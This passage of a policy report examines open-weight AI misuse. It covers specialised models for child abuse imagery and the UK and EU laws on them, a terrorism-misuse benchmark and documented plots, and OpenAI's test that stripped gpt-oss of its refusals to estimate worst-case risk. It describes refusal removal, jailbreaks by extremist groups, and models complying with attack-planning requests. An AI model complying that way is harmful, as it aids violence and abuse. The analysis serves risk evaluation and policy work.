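However, the IWF does not publish a count of images by model. Files sometimes contain data about the software that made them, but offenders can remove it. Regulars on dark-web forums are also probably more careful than other offenders. In 2025 members of the public reported companion chatbot sites that offered abuse images alongside conversations with simulated children. They had found the sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. People who use such sites give up the privacy that the forums require. The IWF does not say which models the sites ran.

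The timing of the rise in videos also suggests that new releases matter. Developers published several open video models in 2025, and the IWF says offenders took them up at once. Until then, its analysts had mostly seen face-swaps and similar fakes. Within a year they were seeing long scenes with several characters, and later with sound. The IWF says only that the new models "may also have contributed" to the rise, and the way it counts videos justifies that caution. But if they did contribute, their marginal risk was well above zero, because offenders could not have got the same results from earlier open models, and those on the forums would not use the closed video models that existed.

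Some people argue that wholly artificial pictures harm nobody, or might even replace real abuse material. The IWF says there is no evidence that they work as a substitute. It cites a Finnish survey of 5,171 people who viewed abuse material on the dark web, in which 44% said viewing it had made them think about seeking contact with children. The survey was not about AI imagery, and the answers can't prove that the material caused the thoughts. The case against a model trained on Olivia's pictures would stand even if wholly artificial pictures were harmless, because every new picture it makes is of her.

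### The UK offence

Making, possessing or distributing AI-generated child sexual abuse images was already illegal in the UK, but owning a model built to produce them was not. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law in spring 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating such images. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so a file of model weights qualifies. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

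People have a defence if they did not know what they had and had no reason to suspect it, or if someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A company that stores other people's files commits no offence if it did not know about the model when the user uploaded it and removes it promptly once it finds out. Directors and managers can be guilty if their company commits the offence with their consent.

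As of 25 August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* marked the offence as not yet in force in England and Wales, Scotland or Northern Ireland. The Act lets ministers choose the start date, and Scotland and Northern Ireland decide separately. No prosecutions have come to light, and prosecutors cannot bring any until the offence is in force.

A related offence of making or supplying nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, took effect on 29 June 2026. It does not cover possession, and the maximum sentence is three years. The prosecution has to show that a reasonable person would think the defendant was making or supplying the tool to create fake nudes. A defendant can answer that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using it without the subject's consent. The operator of a hosted app could check every upload,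 for example, but a developer who publishes weights would have to take most such steps before release. In October 2026 the Home Office issued guidance to police on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

The government says the offence on abuse-image generators targets people who optimise models to make such images and will not criminalise AI developers. That protects the makers of general image models, which many artists and designers use. It also leaves a large gap, because a general model may be able to produce abuse imagery without anyone adapting it. A model fine-tuned for adult pornography is a harder case, because its owner could say it was never meant to depict children, and prosecutors would need other evidence, such as messages or the images themselves.

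The law is most useful against people who deal with others. According to the factsheet, some offenders make significant profits by selling specialised models. Sellers have to advertise, take payment and deliver a file, and police can investigate each step without help from the model's developer. The offence also applies to UK nationals and UK companies acting abroad. The law is much less useful against a foreign seller who never enters the UK, or a forum whose operators hide their identity.

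People who use a specialised model alone at home are the hardest to find. The possession offence lets police charge them after a search, but police first need a reason to search. Another part of the Act lets border officers require travellers to unlock their devices if the officers reasonably suspect that the devices hold abuse material. A scan then compares the files with a police database of known images in about 15 seconds, but it would miss a newly generated image. Police could add fingerprints of known specialised models to such a database, although changing a file even slightly defeats an exact match.

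### Testing a model without breaking the law

The laws against abuse images also made it hard to find out whether a model could produce them, because a developer whose test produced one would have created an illegal image. In November 2025 the government proposed a defence for authorised testers. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, presenting it to the House of Lords. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that technology companies and child-safety charities could use the defence to assess models before release.

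The Act lets the Secretary of State decide who may test and for what purpose. According to the factsheet, this could include permission to possess specialised models, for example to learn what they can do. A useful test of an open-weight model would cover fine-tuned versions as well as the original.

The IWF points out that no law requires companies to test, before release, whether their models can produce child sexual abuse imagery, or to share the results. Skipping the test is riskier for a developer that publishes the weights, because it cannot recall them if someone later reports a problem.

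### The EU ban

The EU has banned the tools through product regulation. Its AI Act has prohibited AI systems for nudification and for generating child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The Act mainly binds companies and others who put AI systems on the market or use them in their work. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

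Laws against these tools should work best against commercial apps. The IWF describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of nudification apps, and 11 boys were identified as having made or shared the pictures. Teenagers like these boys depend on a finished product, usually one they can find through a search or an advertisement. If the app disappears, many will not install a local model instead.

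It is less clear whether the ban covers people who publish or host weights. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to banned practices, so giving a system away for free doesn't avoid the ban. But the Act bans systems, and it treats a model as a component that becomes a system only once someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A company that runs a nudification app on an open-weight model has clearly supplied a system. Someone who uploads only the weights might argue that they have not, and a repository might argue that it only stores a file for somebody else. Courts have not had time to settle either argument.

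The AI Act also does not make possession a crime, and it exempts private individuals from the duties it places on users. A proposed revision of the directive on child sexual abuse would make it a crime to create, fine-tune, possess, distribute or offer models designed for abuse imagery. EU legislators were still negotiating it in March 2026, when the IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) called for a ban on the tools as well as the images. AI abuse images were not yet illegal in every member state. The IWF was still urging the EU to act when it released its figures for the first half of 2026.

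| Law | Making or supplying the tool | Possessing it | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence on abuse-image generators | Crime | Crime | 5 years in prison | Passed; not in force on 25 August 2026 |
| UK offence on nudification tools | Crime | Not covered | 3 years in prison | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| EU AI Act ban | Banned | Not covered | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
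| Revised EU directive | Would be a crime | Would be a crime | Under negotiation | Proposed |

American law also matters, because American companies run several of the main repositories. In its March report, the IWF found no US federal law that explicitly criminalised specialised models. It also described a district court ruling that the US constitution may protect purely private possession of AI abuse imagery, though not its production.

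### Removing models and cleaning training data

Repositories can act faster than courts. They can delete a specialised model as soon as someone reports it, and they can refuse whole categories of model. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular repository for image models, banned models that reproduce real people, under pressure from payment processors. Two months later 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models, mostly of celebrities, to Hugging Face. A ban therefore achieves much more if other repositories adopt it too.

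Under the British rule, hosts are liable only for what they know about, so repositories have a good reason to respond to reports but a weaker one to search for themselves. The IWF or the police could help by giving repositories fingerprints of known specialised models, as they already do with images. These measures would not remove the 202 models on the dark-web forum, whose operators want them there, but they would make such models harder for non-members to come across.

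Developers can also remove abuse images from the data they train on. In December 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public index of billions of web images, linked to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Developers had used LAION's data to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, one of the most widely copied open image models. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the index, withdrew it. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, after removing 2,236 links with help from the IWF and others.

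Cleaning the data stops developers from training on pictures of real abuse, which is reason enough to do it, but it is a weaker safeguard against misuse. The IWF notes that a model can combine things it has learned separately, so one trained on innocent pictures of children and legal pornography may still be able to produce abuse imagery. A developer could leave out all sexual content, which would make the model less useful to some legitimate users, but offenders could still train the model on what was left out. Developers of language models also filter dangerous text from training data, and this works best when the missing knowledge is hard to find. Many of these offenders already have large collections of abuse images and trade them on the same forums as the models, so filtering is likely to work less well here. Cleaning also does nothing about older models, and Stable Diffusion had been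 available for download for two years by the time LAION published its cleaned index.

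## Terrorist use of open-weight models

When public accounts of a terrorist plot name the AI tool, it is usually ChatGPT. Most of the evidence on terrorism and open-weight models therefore comes from tests of which requests the models will answer, not from attacks. People planning an attack still have as good a reason to use a model that nobody monitors as offenders on dark-web forums, who avoid hosted image generators because a company's records could send them to prison.

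### The pilot benchmark

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, published the first results of a benchmark for terrorist misuse of AI. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) describes the benchmark as the first of its kind. Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation, and his colleagues listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism (151 according to the press release) and tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. They sent each written request once, in English, without using a jailbreak or trying again after a refusal, and graded nearly 2,500 responses.

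The requests came in three versions with the same technical content. In one the user stated a wish to cause harm, in another the user gave no harmful purpose, and in the third the user claimed to be a researcher.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Full refusals | 57% of responses |
| Refusal or warning, followed by the content anyway | 15% of responses |
| Compliance when the user announced a harmful purpose | 17% |
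| Compliance when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |
| Real help beyond what a web search would find | About a third of responses |
| Compliance by the two stripped models | 89% and 100% |

Each model gave only about 90 responses, or little more than one for each type of misuse and stated purpose. That is enough for an overall picture but not for firm conclusions about how one model handles one subject.

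A model probably should treat a researcher differently from someone who says they want to kill people, so the jump from 17% to 42% may be partly justified. But anyone can claim to be a researcher, and nobody can check the claim when the model runs on a private computer.

The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Hadley suspects that developers trained their models to refuse the questions they expected. Some of these requests are also hard to refuse without hurting other people, such as dissidents, who need much the same advice as terrorists on how to avoid surveillance.

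### Uplift over a web search

To measure uplift, the testers used software to search the web for each request and collect what a competent person could have found in a similar time. They then graded how far the model's response went beyond those results. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, they also considered accuracy, because a wrong answer would not help the user.

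According to the German broadcaster DW, 32% of all responses passed this test. On the weapons questions, 15 of the 27 models went beyond public information at least once, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. Only four of the models were closed, so at least 11 of the 15 and five of the nine were open-weight.

This is a better measure than a count of refusals, but poor searches would make every model look more dangerous. The grades also measure uplift over the web, which differs from the marginal risk of publishing one more model because a plotter can already download older open-weight models.

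Hadley calls every figure in the pilot a lower bound, because real users rephrase their questions and keep going. That is fair for how readily the models answer, but not for how much harm results. Nobody tried to carry out the instructions, and someone with a usable answer may still fail to get the materials, make a mistake or lose their nerve.

CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that a larger run followed in October, covering more than 130 models, and that three in five failed. One complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail a model, whatever its overall score. A model that answered an average of one such request in 300 would have about a 63% chance of failing a test with 300 of them. The rule makes sense if one answer is all an attacker needs, but it makes the failure rate impossible to compare with the pilot's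 percentages.

### Open, closed and stripped models

Anthropic's Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 family from Abu Dhabi ranked safest in the pilot. MiniMax, from China, came close behind. The two stripped models and two from Mistral came last. Tech Against Terrorism concludes that being open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones.

The pilot supports that conclusion for models as their developers released them, though not very strongly. It included only four closed models, so a single unusually restrictive or permissive model could change their average a great deal. The Falcon3 models are also small, so they may have given less help partly because they contain less knowledge.

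Closed models have failed in other tests too. In *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, Meyer (2026) reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help them plan a fictitious bombing and an attack on the electrical grid.

An open-weight model's ranking applies only to the version that was tested. Outsiders had made the two stripped models from published weights, and anyone could download them from mainstream repositories. If every model received an equal share of the requests, leaving these two out would raise the rate of full refusals only from 57% to about 61%, so they do not explain the pilot's poor overall results. But they make Falcon3's high ranking much less reassuring, because someone could strip Falcon3 in the same way. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used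 at scale’* (2026) describes a study in which researchers there and at FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested.

Stripping a model of its refusals can damage it, and Hadley writes that stripping becomes harder and less certain as models get larger. A model that complies with every request may therefore give worse answers than the original was capable of giving.

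### Which models terrorists have used

Hadley's organisation also tracks public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. Those deaths might have happened even if the attackers had not used AI. The published totals do not separate open-weight models from closed ones.

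The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, identifies at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026). One suspect was a teenager arrested in Montreal in August 2026, but the police did not say which tool he had allegedly used.

Individual cases are more informative. The deadliest is the explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the American think tank CSIS, the charge sheet reportedly also mentions YouTube. In France, a 17-year-old arrested for planning attacks confirmed that he had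 used ChatGPT, according to *French Teen Used ChatGPT to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (OECD, 2025).

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures and misuse, also includes three cases involving ChatGPT. In *Incident 886*, the suspect in the 2025 Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas reportedly used ChatGPT to look up already public information. In *Incident 1490*, a 16-year-old allegedly asked it about possible attacks before trying to stab an officer at a police station in Israel. In *Incident 1625*, a man accused of plotting to attack the Louvre and Jewish residents of Paris said he had only been curious. None of these accounts mentions a model that the suspect ran on his own computer.

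The evidence on organised groups is more detailed. Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, studied the two main factions of Boko Haram in Nigeria, including the Islamic State's West Africa Province (ISWAP). HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 interviews with 27 former members. They described using AI to plan attacks, fix and design weapons, stay hidden, and review past missions. Some units had AI teams of five to 20 people, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that Juelich told AFP the groups had adopted AI much faster and more systematically than researchers had thought.

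Some of the six tools the former members named were built on open-weight models. They included DeepSeek and Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's apps, which used Llama. But the groups seem to have used them as hosted services. ISWAP had paid subscriptions, and Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that members got around safeguards with jailbreaks, deceptive prompts and multiple accounts. People running a model themselves with its safeguards removed would not need multiple accounts. Their use suggests that bans inconvenienced members but did little to stop them.

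Juelich relies on former members' memories, which cannot establish how much deadlier AI made their attacks. ADF Magazine reports that these members were last involved with the groups in 2024. DeepSeek released R1 after that, so any who used DeepSeek as fighters must have used an earlier model. Later summaries have made the findings sound stronger. Juelich writes that users got around "some safeguards", while ICCT describes the ease of bypassing "all guardrails".

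None of these publicly documented attacks or plots clearly involved a locally run open-weight model. This absence means somewhat more for terrorism than it would for fraud or propaganda, where it would mean very little because most culprits are never caught. Police usually seize a suspect's phone and computer after an attack or an arrest, and a model file of several gigabytes is hard to overlook. If local models were already common among terrorists, some should have turned up in court. However, trials can take years, prosecutors need not mention every program they find, and the most careful plotters may not have been caught.

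### The sceptics' argument

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) argues that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. The researchers, who study security at Coventry University, use affordance theory, which examines what a tool lets particular people do, whatever its designer intended. They ask how well generative AI works for terrorists, how easily terrorists can get it, and how it affects the people they want to harm or influence.

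They accept that AI is easy to get and speeds up propaganda and research on targets, but much of that research was already possible with ordinary online information. They are more doubtful about the effect of propaganda. People rarely join a violent movement because of something they read, and a flood of AI-generated content from everyone else makes it harder for terrorists to get attention. Jihadists may also distrust religious messages written by software.

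The record of past warnings about new technology supports their caution. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological research from the 1990s without demonstrating a serious capability. In 2009 President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks, but no one has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Attackers meanwhile turned to knives and vehicles. Glazzard and colleagues add that exaggerating a threat is itself harmful. It diverts money and attention from other counterterrorism work, and the fear of terrorists obtaining weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

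CSIS similarly expects less skilled attackers to become modestly more competent. Its brief notes that a plot still requires money, trust among the plotters and the ability to act under stress. These requirements also give police something to look for when they cannot see the plotters' prompts.

Juelich's study appeared about two months after the Coventry article and weakens part of its argument. The article cites a view that jihadists did not seem to be using generative AI, perhaps because they did not need it, but the study describes two factions in Nigeria that used it and apparently found a need for it. It seems mostly to have made them more efficient at things they had done for years, such as planning attacks and repairing weapons, but greater efficiency can be deadly in a group that attacks often. Broekaert and Clarke, two terrorism researchers who reject both panic and complacency,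 note that tools that make planning easier especially help decentralised movements and the individuals they inspire.

### Hadley's reply

Hadley agrees with nearly all of the sceptics' reasoning but thinks it is a reason to worry more about open weights. Terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple, reliable and easy to adapt. He thinks a model with its safeguards removed, running on a private computer, fits that description. No provider can close the user's account or log their use.

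A local model is harder to detect, and a small one also keeps working without an internet connection once someone has copied it to a laptop. Glazzard and colleagues note that only 13% of people in Chad were online in 2025, which limits the use of hosted chatbots there.

The argument is weaker on price and simplicity. ChatGPT has a free version, works on a phone and is generally more capable than a model that fits on an ordinary laptop. Supporters of extremist groups have pooled money for ChatGPT subscriptions, according to researchers cited by DW. Hadley concedes that nobody could run the largest open-weight models at home, but he worries that someone in a permissive country will offer one without its safeguards as a hosted service. That service would be easy to use, but customers would have to trust the operator with their prompts.

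Whether terrorists move to local models therefore depends largely on how much they fear being watched. The suspects who asked ChatGPT for help evidently did not fear it enough to do so, or did not think about it. That could change if more terrorists go to prison because of their chat records.

Hadley also objects to the idea that only a decisive piece of information counts as uplift. Someone drifting towards violence may get encouragement from a chatbot over weeks, with each answer correcting a small mistake or removing a doubt. This is plausible, but a test that consists of asking each question once cannot measure it.

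### Predictions and proliferation

Both sides in this dispute can explain away almost any evidence. Sceptics can say that in each new case AI merely made terrorists more efficient, and pessimists can say that the worst attack has not happened yet. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, including Juelich, 2026), which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October, tries to avoid this problem by making nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack may occur. It also examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, and presents two hypothetical scenarios.

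The predictions concern a major cyber, biological or chemical attack, so they cannot be fully checked until one happens. Several years without one would not settle whether they were right, and neither would more plots like those described above, which involved bombs and knives. The record so far supports the advice in a Breaking Defense opinion article (2026) that AI companies should treat conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire people who understand conventional attacks.

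The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) treats the spread of AI to armed groups as a proliferation problem, like the spread of weapons. Its *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a project to map how malicious non-state actors could get AI and then judge whether existing arms control and non-proliferation rules could help. UNIDIR's *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, November 2026) examines the growing risk that such actors will acquire published models, and why policy has not kept up.

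Weapons controls do not transfer easily to open-weight models. Inspectors can count missiles or weigh uranium, but copying a model file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing, and hospitals and law firms may be using the same file. The armed groups in Juelich's study also did not need a secret supply route, because they could open ordinary accounts.

Hadley considers open-weight models valuable and does not want to ban them. He would put some duties on the companies that host them, and he wants developers to try removing the safeguards from their own models before release and publish the results. He says he knows of no major open-weight release that came with such a test. He seems to overlook OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, in which it deliberately trained a version of the model for misuse before release. OpenAI tested for biological and hacking risks, but not for help with the kinds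 of attack that terrorists usually carry out.

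## OpenAI's worst-case test before releasing gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers took a copy of the larger model, removed its refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They then compared it with a closed OpenAI model and with existing open-weight models.

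### Testing what an attacker could make

Developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often their model refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that these figures describe only the model as released, and a determined attacker will change it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release. To know what it is releasing, a developer therefore has to test the model without its refusals, and preferably after someone has trained it to cause harm.

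OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it would meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent, a closed product from July 2025, as High in biology, but it could monitor that product's users.

The researchers imagined an attacker who is skilled in machine learning, can collect specialist data and spend more than a million dollars on computing time, but cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained gpt-oss by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that meet a chosen goal. First they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

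OpenAI then trained one version on biology problems with access to a web browser. Some of the problems involved finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, because early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at this task. OpenAI trained another version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. It did not publish either version, and described its methods only in outline.

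### How dangerous the model became

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Paper Notes' summary of the study, lists the scores behind the study's charts. The table compares them with the scores of o3, a closed model from earlier in 2025 that OpenAI had judged to be below High. The expert scores come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and the study.

| Biology test (scores in %) | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss trained for misuse | o3 without refusals | Best other open-weight model | Human experts |
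|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 63 for a strong individual, 80 for the group's most common answers |
| Long answers about biological threats | 0.0 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 (Qwen 3) | About 20 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published procedures | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 36.4 |

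The released model scored zero on the long answers because it refused to give any. Removing the refusals alone raised its score to 62.5, so most of this ability was already in the weights. On the two troubleshooting tests, all the extra training added less than three points, and the model still scored well below the experts.

In the paper's text, gpt-oss scores one point higher than o3 on unwritten knowledge, but in its charts o3 scores 1.2 points higher. Either difference is too small to matter. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the modified model did about as well as o3 on average. "Below o3" is a fair summary of the troubleshooting results, but it understates the modified model's performance in biology as a whole.

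Training gpt-oss for hacking achieved little. On professional-level puzzles, the modified model scored three points below o3 and was not clearly better than before the training. No model could complete any of five simulated attacks on a network without hints. Gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so removing its refusals did not help. It mostly failed because of ordinary mistakes, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

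### The case for release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach the High level in biology or hacking. OpenAI also argued that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability already available, but not much, because at least one existing open-weight model scored close to it on most of the biology tests. According to Wallace and colleagues, these findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

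OpenAI tested gpt-oss at close to its worst, but did not measure the worst case for the other open-weight models. It did not train them for misuse or give them a browser in its main tests. They could probably have scored higher, which would make the marginal risk of gpt-oss even smaller. The study is good evidence that gpt-oss was not much more dangerous than the models people could already download, but weaker evidence that gpt-oss or those models were safe.

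### How small steps add up

At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. During testing, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, so OpenAI added both to the comparison. In its model card, OpenAI cites the progress of these models as a reason gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The new models thus strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss without making it any safer. Alibaba and Moonshot could now cite gpt-oss to make the same argument for their next models.

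After being trained for misuse, gpt-oss scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, 4.4 points above the next best open-weight model. If each later release beat the one before it by 4.4 points, the sixth after gpt-oss would score 54.6%, just above the human experts. Together the six releases would have added 26.4 points, even though each developer could truthfully report adding only 4.4.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and write that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

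How much this matters depends on the harm. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that society can respond to criminals hacking with open-weight models as the attacks appear, whereas a superintelligent AI planning a takeover would try to give no warning. That is a reasonable argument for tolerating some marginal risk of hacking, because victims can repair their systems and companies can fix the flaws. The argument is much weaker for biology, where the first serious case could be a pandemic.

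### OpenAI as its own judge

The High threshold is meant to be an absolute limit, which would stop a series of small steps, but outsiders do not know exactly where it is.

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked very urgent. OpenAI improved the tests as a result, for example by adding more training on faulty procedures and separating wrong answers from refusals.

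In its review, METR (2025) could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the published study and an earlier draft.

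One of METR's urgent recommendations was to set out clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR therefore counted the recommendation as only partly addressed. Without the thresholds, readers cannot check how close gpt-oss's published scores came to them.

Dropping one test from OpenAI's criteria might have mattered, because before the gpt-oss study o3 had already beaten the expert level on all four of OpenAI's biology tests except ProtocolQA. One outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it provided a safety signal that no other test did. That decision looks better in light of TroubleshootingBench, a test OpenAI introduced with gpt-oss, on which o3 also fell short of the experts.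 Still, OpenAI wanted to release the model, and it also chose the tests, set the limit and decided whether the model had crossed it.

### What the test could not rule out

Few criminals have a million dollars to spend on computing, and nobody outside OpenAI has its training software, so the study probably overstates what most attackers could have achieved in August 2025.

But the test does not establish the model's maximum capability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used fairly simple tools, and further training on biology texts might have taught the model more. On one of SecureBio's tests of virology problems, gpt-oss scored 42.2% with its refusals removed. It scored only 36.4% after the researchers had added browsing and biology training, but an attacker could keep whichever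 version worked best.

OpenAI also left better-resourced organisations out of its scenario. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the result. Such a company could do this without intending any harm. Attackers also gain an advantage over time, because anyone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can combine it with tools and data from 2026, which OpenAI's tests did not cover.

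The test also covered only biology and hacking. For other kinds of misuse, OpenAI measured how often the released model avoided unsafe answers, the kind of figure that Wallace and colleagues criticise. In a set of difficult conversations, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers 93% of the time on extremism and 69% on non-violent wrongdoing.

A worst-case test for fraud might not have changed the decision to release gpt-oss, since older models could already write convincing messages. A new model's usefulness to a scammer or a police force may depend less on its highest test score than on its price, the languages it handles and the hardware it needs. Gpt-oss-120b fits on a single high-end AI chip, and the smaller model can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Wallace and colleagues say such practical differences could affect marginal risk, but they counted only test scores.

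### What other developers have published

Few comparable tests have appeared. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of the gpt-oss release without presenting evaluations like OpenAI's. *Beyond the Binary*, an earlier paper by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), says that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models of the time without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. It also points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

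One reason is the computing power required. Casper and colleagues note that tests involving retraining need a lot of it, and that repositories hold thousands of models. But OpenAI's results suggest that a test needing much less computing power would reveal most of the biological risk. After the researchers removed the refusals and gave gpt-oss a browser, the specialised biology training added between 0.3 and 4.6 points on the four tests in the table. A small developer could at least test a version of its own model with the refusals removed and publish the scores.

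An outside test would still be better than relying on the developer's word, and government testing of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is one attempt at outside testing.

### Proposals for a common rule

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, wants developers to specify which threat actors they are worried about before they start testing. Zhang examined the safety policies of 12 AI developers and found that many used terms such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" without defining them. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major publishers of open-weight models, had mostly not disclosed their assumptions about threat actors.

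Zhang's profiles describe an attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Specifying these would make test results easier to interpret. For instance, whether 367 attempts at a hacking puzzle is a serious obstacle depends on how long the attacker has and whether anyone is watching. OpenAI specified its imagined attacker's skills and computing budget, but not how long the attacker would persist. Writing the profile in advance would also make it harder for a developer to choose a weaker attacker after seeing the results.

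The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 combines worst-case and marginal tests, and sorts models into three zones. A model is green, meaning suitable for full release, only if the risk would remain broadly acceptable after someone had removed its safeguards or trained it for misuse. Yellow means the release should be restricted or gradual, and red means it should be suspended. Under the framework, developers should repeat the affected tests after any material change to the model, and periodically check whether small increases in risk have added up. The framework also sets a lower risk limit for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer cannot add controls later.

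One part of the framework has the same weakness as OpenAI's marginal argument. It recommends the most thorough testing for models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. As closed models improve, an open-weight model can move into the lighter category without becoming any safer. The framework's fixed "red lines" should prevent the worst results, but they depend on developers applying them honestly. The framework also leaves the final threshold to a "holistic judgment", much as OpenAI does.

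Özcan and colleagues would instead make openness depend on demonstrated safety, with stricter conditions for more capable models. In future, some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 gradually. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

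A gradual release gives the developer time to change its mind. But early testers would need to be able to retrain the model, because testing it only as a hosted service would miss what an attacker could do with the weights. Giving verified users the weights is riskier than giving them access to a service, because a single leaked copy could make the weights public.

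## Safeguards built into the weights: filtering the training data

OpenAI's test showed that most of gpt-oss's ability to answer questions about biological threats was already in its weights, even though the model refused to answer them. Instead of relying on refusals, a developer could leave dangerous subjects out of the training data. An attacker would then have to find good material on those subjects and train the model on it.

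In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea by training language models from scratch, with and without documents on dual-use biology, which could help both medicine and weapons research. The researchers worked at Oxford University, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and EleutherAI, which had published GPT-J.

### How the filter selects documents

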